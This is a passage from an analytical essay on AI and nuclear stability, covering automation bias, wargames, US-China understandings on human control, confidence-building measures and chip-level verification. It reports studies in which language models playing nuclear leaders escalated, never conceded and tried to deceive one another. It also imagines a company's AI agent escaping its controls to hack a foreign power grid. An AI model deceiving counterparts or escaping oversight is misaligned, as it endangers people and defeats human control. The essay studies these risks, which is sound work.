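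States can also delegate the decision to fire, at least in part. Most accounts of Perimeter, a Soviet Cold War system, suggest that if it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets to transmit the order. Russia has since described Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that could in theory wait near an enemy coast for years. Horowitz thinks most leaders value control too much to build such weapons, but acknowledges that Russia is a large exception. Uncrewed submarines or bombers could make a small nuclear power feel safer, because they could stay on patrol for months.

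States may also be tempted to delegate to make their threats more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz found in survey experiments that a nuclear threat may be more credible when it is backed by an automated system, because people then have less chance to back down. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which describes that work, points out that a weak state in a crisis might see automation as a way to make its deterrent believable, even though it would lose the chance to correct a mistake.

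### Trust in the machine and in one's own missiles

Horowitz suggests that the alarming and reassuring arguments may each be right at a different time. New technologies often pass through three stages, which differ in how closely people's trust matches what the technology can do.

| Stage | How much people trust the system | Main nuclear danger |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | More than it deserves | Officers act on a false warning, or leaders overrate their ability to find enemy missiles |
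| Trust gap | Less than it deserves | Officers ignore a good system that could have exposed a false warning |
| Calibration | About as much as it deserves | Accidents become less likely, though attacks and rare failures remain possible |

In 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft after trusting a system that had misidentified the planes, an example of automation bias. Laboratory studies by Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people monitoring instruments did better with no automated aid than with one that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events it did not flag and followed its advice even when good evidence contradicted it. Horowitz's example of a trust gap is the Union generals in the American Civil War who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better ones that were available.

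The stages are useful for thinking about the problem but hard to use for prediction. Some technologies never go through a period of hype, and an accident can send an army back from confidence to distrust. An officer also cannot easily tell which stage the army is in, because overconfident people think they are well calibrated. A little too much distrust may be desirable in early warning, as Horowitz acknowledges.

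Frequent updates could also keep a military from reaching the last stage, because calibration comes from experience with a system's strengths and failures. If the Pentagon replaces its models within 30 days of each new release, what its officers learned about the old model may not apply to the new one.

Horowitz argues that the risks a state takes with AI depend above all on how much it trusts its second-strike forces. A state that is sure it could retaliate can keep people in charge and wait for better information, while one that fears a disarming attack has more reason to accept a fast but unreliable system. This would explain why American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI at the core of their nuclear forces while Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. It also suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, will be more tempted by automation.

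As a leader in military AI gets better at finding a rival's missiles, the rival becomes more likely to automate its warning systems or delegate authority to launch the missiles. The leader then faces a higher risk of accidental war, even if it never intended to attack and keeps its own nuclear forces under careful human control. It may be safer if its rivals are confident that they can retaliate.

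There is still little evidence that states automate nuclear warning and launch because they doubt they could retaliate after a first strike. The Soviet Union built Perimeter when it already had thousands of nuclear warheads, which seems to contradict the claim unless confidence in a second strike includes confidence that someone will be alive to order it. Russia and North Korea are also autocracies, and Horowitz suggests that autocrats may favour automation because they do not trust their officers to obey, so both explanations fit these two countries. China could provide a better test because its growing arsenal should make it more confident that it could retaliate. If China handed more of its nuclear warning and launch procedures to machines anyway, fear of a disarming strike would be a poor explanation.

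### Experiments and simulations

Researchers can't run a nuclear crisis as an experiment, so they have studied parts of the problem separately. In a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to advice from AI. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after seeing advice from either a human or an algorithm. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

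The large sample from a range of countries makes this good evidence that a little familiarity with AI can be dangerous. It supports training officers thoroughly, since a short course might make them more confident without improving their judgment. But the participants were members of the public and no one's life depended on their answers, so the experiment does not show how often a trained warning officer would believe a false alarm. The researchers also could not assign knowledge of AI at random, so people who knew more about it may have differed in other ways.

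*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame in which players managed a future confrontation between states in East Asia. Both sides had many autonomous systems, whose speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. The report also concludes that machines might miss signals that a human opponent would understand, especially attempts to de-escalate.

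A wargame like this can reveal a way for a crisis to go wrong that planners had overlooked, but not how likely it is, because the designers chose the scenario and the machines' behavior, and different players might have chosen differently. This game also covered conventional forces, not software that decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

More recent studies let language models make the decisions. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models each run a simulated world of eight countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive. Telling them to imitate a pacifist or an "aggressive sociopath" did not significantly change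 their choices, which suggests that models may be unreliable stand-ins for foreign leaders.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95 per cent of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, though all-out strategic attacks were rare. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever conceded or withdrew, even when it was losing badly. They also tried to deceive each other and reasoned at length about what their opponents believed. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

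That change under a deadline is worrying because a faster conventional war would also create time pressure. But the 95 per cent figure doesn't estimate what would happen in a real crisis, because the game's rules offered nuclear options at every turn and no real cities were at risk. Twenty-one games are also too few to show how each model would respond to changes in the scenario, and newer models may behave differently. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests models on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation.

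Language models are more likely to influence a nuclear crisis as advisers than as commanders. A staff officer with ten minutes to prepare a briefing might ask a model for a list of options. If the model behaved like those in Payne's games, the list would include many ways to increase pressure but none to back down, and the president might not know that those options had been left out.

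## How the United States and China try to limit accidents and misreading

The United States and China both want to avoid a nuclear war that starts with a false alarm or a stray drone. Since 2024 their leaders have reached three understandings that could make such a war less likely. None of them limits weapons or computing power or provides for inspections.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) reports that the two countries had never agreed on this before. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said nobody feared an imminent handover of nuclear weapons to AI and called the principle "a good place to start", according to The Edge Singapore.

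Two months earlier, China had declined to sign the Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action, which also called for human control of nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). The Seoul text was broader because it covered every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons, which would include warning of an attack. The statement in Peru covers only the decision itself, so a president could respect it while acting on a warning that no person had checked. China may have accepted the Peru statement because it was narrower, or because it preferred dealing with one government to endorsing a conference text.

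Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) still describes the statement as helpful because it eased concern that the major nuclear powers might automate a launch.

### A dialogue and a channel for incidents

AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors. In September, shortly before Xi's return visit to Washington, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials at the meeting proposed a dialogue through which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security.

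*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes what each government published after the Washington summit. The American text announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text was less specific, saying that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and that AI "must be kept under human control", a phrase that does not mention weapons.

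The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but Chinese officials kept writing "AI". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, while researchers use it only for future systems. By the researchers' definition, a targeting program that mistook a Chinese ferry for a warship would not cause an "SI incident".

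The American wording also leaves "incident" undefined. The term might mean a drone crossing a border, a company's model breaking into foreign computers, or the theft of a model. The wording also does not specify how soon a government would have to report an incident, or to whom.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the agreement in three ways. These would have different effects if, for example, a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets.

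| Bessent's wording | Could the drones choose their own targets? |
|---|---|
| Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes | Probably not |
| AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Only if the attack is not "major" |
| "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Yes, because the general launched it |

Even the strictest version depends on what counts as involvement. Involvement could mean that an officer approves each target, or only that an officer watches a screen and can stop the attack. Directive 3000.09 does not require approval of each attack, so American forces could probably comply with the looser versions without changing their practices.

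The Chinese accounts do not mention an agreement on military decisions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it always under human control. In the longer Chinese-language report by Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, Trump proposes cooperation on superintelligence in the same sentence as farm products and energy. Neither account mentions the exchange on AI that was due by November.

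Bessent may still be right, since official accounts of summits leave a great deal out. But without a text that both governments accept, neither can easily hold the other to the promise. Trump told NBC that the leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). More than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

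The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Xinhua uses this phrase for the relationship as a whole, including trade and Taiwan, so the plan may contain little about nuclear forces or AI.

### How confidence-building measures work

Lonergan treats the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other's behavior. Such measures, like a hotline or notice of an exercise, leave both sides' forces unchanged. Arms control limits what states may build, test or deploy. Because it can change who would win a war, governments usually want proof that the other side is complying. Lonergan notes that the September 2026 arrangements include no enforcement or verification and would not slow AI development in either country or alter the balance between them.

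Such measures require little of either side, so they are possible even between governments that expect AI to decide their rivalry. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan has similar ambitions. But Lonergan thinks both countries also worry about AI's role in nuclear decisions. China's leaders also see AI as a danger to the Communist Party's rule, so they might want to use the channel for matters that Americans would not consider security incidents, such as a chatbot that spreads criticism of the party.

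A confidence-building measure changes what an observer infers from an ambiguous event. Suppose an American drone turns towards a Chinese ship. The captain thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is attacking and a 90 per cent chance that it has malfunctioned. The two countries have agreed that malfunctioning drones will broadcast a distress signal. In practice nine in ten manage to, and one attacker in five fakes it. If the captain hears the signal, the chance of an attack falls to

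(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 2.4 per cent.

If the captain hears nothing, it rises to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 47 per cent.

The signal usually calms the captain, but a captain who has come to expect it will be alarmed when it doesn't come. An unreliable signal could therefore cause the clash it was meant to prevent. A hotline that nobody answers could do the same. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

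The incident channel would also be tested if an American company's AI agent escaped its controls and broke into the computers of a Chinese power company. Chinese officials might mistake this for the start of a military attack. A prompt American warning could prevent that, but only if American officials knew about the escape, were willing to admit it, and had been truthful often enough for China to believe them.

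### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly shadowed each other, cut across each other's paths and aimed their guns at one another. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and in May 1972 the American navy secretary, John Warner, and the head of the Soviet navy, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow.

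The agreement set rules for how commanders should behave near the other side's forces. Ships following another ship had to stay far enough away not to endanger it, and could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at it. Crews had to use agreed signals to announce their movements. Pilots had to approach with caution and could not perform aerobatics over ships or drop objects near them. Each side agreed to give several days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft, report incidents through naval attachés, and meet the other every year to review what had gone wrong.

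The agreement did not limit the size of the two navies, restrict where they could sail, or set a minimum distance between ships.

American naval officials judged in the 1980s that serious incidents had become much rarer. Large American and Soviet fleets had faced each other in the Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 without fighting. The agreement was not the only reason, because relations had begun to improve before Warner and Gorshkov signed it. But the annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan worsened relations, which suggests that both navies found them useful.

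The agreement had several advantages that are missing for military AI. A captain could see whether the other ship was obeying the rules. Both navies had crews at risk in a collision, and either could retaliate in kind if harassed. Naval officers ran the annual reviews and could discuss a dangerous manoeuvre without turning it into a dispute about the Cold War.

It was much less useful against deliberate risk-taking. In February 1988, two Soviet warships intentionally bumped two American warships that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea.

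In 2014, the United States and China agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air. But in October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. Chinese strategists have long suspected that safety rules only encourage American forces to operate near China's coast. Better rules will not make American patrols there safe if China wants them to feel dangerous.

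### Rules for machines that meet at sea

In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. States would agree on how their autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near other forces, and on how to share information and consult after an incident. Horowitz and Scharre also discussed marking autonomous systems so that others could recognise them, and keeping them out of certain areas.

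An agreement of this kind could reduce accidents. It would also help each side understand why the other's vessels manoeuvre as they do, which was rarely in doubt in 1972. When a Soviet destroyer swerved towards an American ship, the Americans could assume that a Soviet officer had ordered it. An uncrewed vessel may swerve because someone ordered it to, because it was programmed to or because it malfunctioned, and the other side needs to know which.

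Rules written for human officers would need rewriting for machines. An officer can follow an instruction to use caution, but a machine needs a measurable rule, such as staying 500 metres away or stopping on an agreed radio signal. Precise rules are easier to check but also easier to exploit. If a Chinese captain knew that American vessels always turned away at 500 metres, the captain could force them out of an area by sailing towards them.

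States may harass uncrewed systems more freely because nobody is aboard, but for the same reason the victim may find it easier not to retaliate. In December 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, and China returned it within a week. Seizing a crewed vessel would have been far more dangerous. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike that might have killed people.

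Countries can check compliance with the proposed rule on distances at sea without inspecting any software. A radar operator can see whether a drone kept its distance, regardless of who or what was steering it. This makes the rule more practical than a general promise to keep humans involved, but it covers much less. For example, it would not restrict a program that recommends targets in a headquarters.

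Unofficial talks could help to work out such rules. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, an American and a Chinese author discuss steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Exchanges like this let both sides try out ideas before officials have to defend them. Chatham House suggests that either government could also share its analysis of particular AI systems and the risks it sees in them, and the other could then correct any mistakes in it.

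### Why human control is hard to verify

A drone that an officer sends to destroy a radar station can fly the same course as one that chose the station on its own. Satellites would record the same explosion in either case, and wreckage might show what the drone could do but not whether anyone approved the attack.

Inspectors could learn more inside a headquarters, but not enough. They could confirm that a launch console needs two officers to turn keys, if the host country showed them the real console. They would find it much harder to prove that no other program could send the same order. Even with a complete copy of the software, they could not tell whether officers study each recommendation for 10 minutes or approve it in 20 seconds.

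Governments also have good reasons to keep inspectors away from nuclear command systems. Knowing how an order travels from the president to a missile crew would help an enemy interrupt it.

Sealed records could help after an accident. Each weapon would log who approved an attack and when. Every day, its owner would give the other country a digital fingerprint of the logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters them but does not reveal their contents. If a drone then hit the wrong ship, the owner could release the relevant log, and the other country could check it against the fingerprint. A match would prove that nobody had altered the log since the fingerprint was shared, but not that the log was true in the first place.

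An unverified promise can still hold if breaking it brings little benefit. That is probably true of the 2024 statement, at least while both governments trust their second-strike forces. The Shenzhen understanding is more fragile because, in a conventional war, the side that removed people from its targeting decisions could act faster, and its enemy might not find out until afterwards.

### What hardware guarantees could add

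Some researchers want to build verification into the chips that run AI. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a "guarantee processor" attached to an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It could produce claims about what the chip had done or would do, which outsiders could verify. For example, a data centre's operator might prove that it had followed agreed safety rules while training a model, without handing over the model.

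Both countries would first have to trust the device, and each would fear that the other had hidden a weakness in it. Aarne and Petrie point out that people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two American encryption standards. Such distrust already affects American chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

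American and Chinese engineers could design the guarantee processor together and justify every choice to each other. If they could not cooperate that closely, each country could make its own processor and every AI chip could carry both. The chip would shut down if the two processors gave different results, so neither country could cheat through its own processor alone. The processors would still need an enclosure that both countries trusted, perhaps with one enclosure inside another.

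International staff would also have to watch the factories and test finished devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one device in every thousand very thoroughly. If a cheat slips *n* compromised devices into production and inspectors sample a share *p*, the chance that they pick at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

With *p* = 0.001, this gives:

| Compromised devices | Chance that the sample includes one |
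|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Sampling is therefore good at catching a country trying to train a large model in secret, because that takes many chips, but it would probably miss a handful of chips. Aarne and Petrie warn that a few compromised chips could be enough to use a model in forbidden ways, and that a single one might be enough to steal it. They would add other safeguards, including tracking chips from the factory onwards and having intelligence agencies look for hidden data centres.

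The scheme concentrates on the most powerful chips because small amounts of unregistered computing power would probably escape it. This focus is reasonable for controlling frontier models but seriously limits the scheme's use for weapons. The computer in a Lancet drone is far less powerful than a data centre, and a finished targeting program needs only modest hardware. Even a perfect guarantee that a program waits for an officer's approval would not show that the officer thought about the decision before approving it.

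Politics may be a bigger obstacle than engineering, because China would have to admit foreign monitors to its chip factories while the United States was trying to hold those factories back. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington again tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. Bessent said afterwards that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it was allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own supply.

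### A wider norm or two states' freedom of action

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in October that China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" for AI, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Understandings between two powers have spread to others before. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeated the statement in January 2022, and Trump, Xi and Putin did so again at a three-way meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

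However, states can adopt shared language without changing their behaviour much. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine a few weeks after the 2022 statement, then used nuclear threats to discourage Western help. The three leaders' new declaration promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but sets out no steps. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

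That dialogue could still be a way to bring Russia into the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. Russia's agreement would matter more than most other countries', given its interest in Perimeter and uncrewed nuclear weapons. But talks between these governments break down easily. The United States and China last met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

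Critics of the three-way summit thought its purpose was to free large states from outside constraints. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research institute, told Reuters, "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, argued that nearly every commitment in the declaration shields the three leaders from accountability, repeats an old vow or merely expresses a wish for more fuel. These criticisms concern the declaration, which also attacked international courts, not the understanding on military AI.

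The two countries' conduct on AI still gives the critics some support. Neither endorsed the latest summit text on responsible military AI. The United States had not wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the Geneva conference ended without one only hours after Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding. Trump said on the day of the summit that he opposed strong regulation of AI. Other states have no say in the terms of a private understanding between two leaders, and no grounds for complaint if either leader ignores it.

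An arrangement between the United States and China can be worthwhile even if no other country joins, because a misunderstanding between them could be so destructive. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement also began with two powers, the United States and the Soviet Union. From 1986 the Soviet Union signed similar agreements with Britain, West Germany, France and several other countries, and in 2014 more than twenty Pacific navies, including China's, adopted a common code for unplanned encounters. Other navies could copy the 1972 agreement because it was public and set out what captains should do.

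The 2024 nuclear statement has the first of these qualities and is simple enough for other nuclear powers to adopt. The Shenzhen understanding has neither, so for now it mostly leaves the two leaders free to act as they choose. They could change that by publishing agreed wording, perhaps when they meet in Miami in mid-December.
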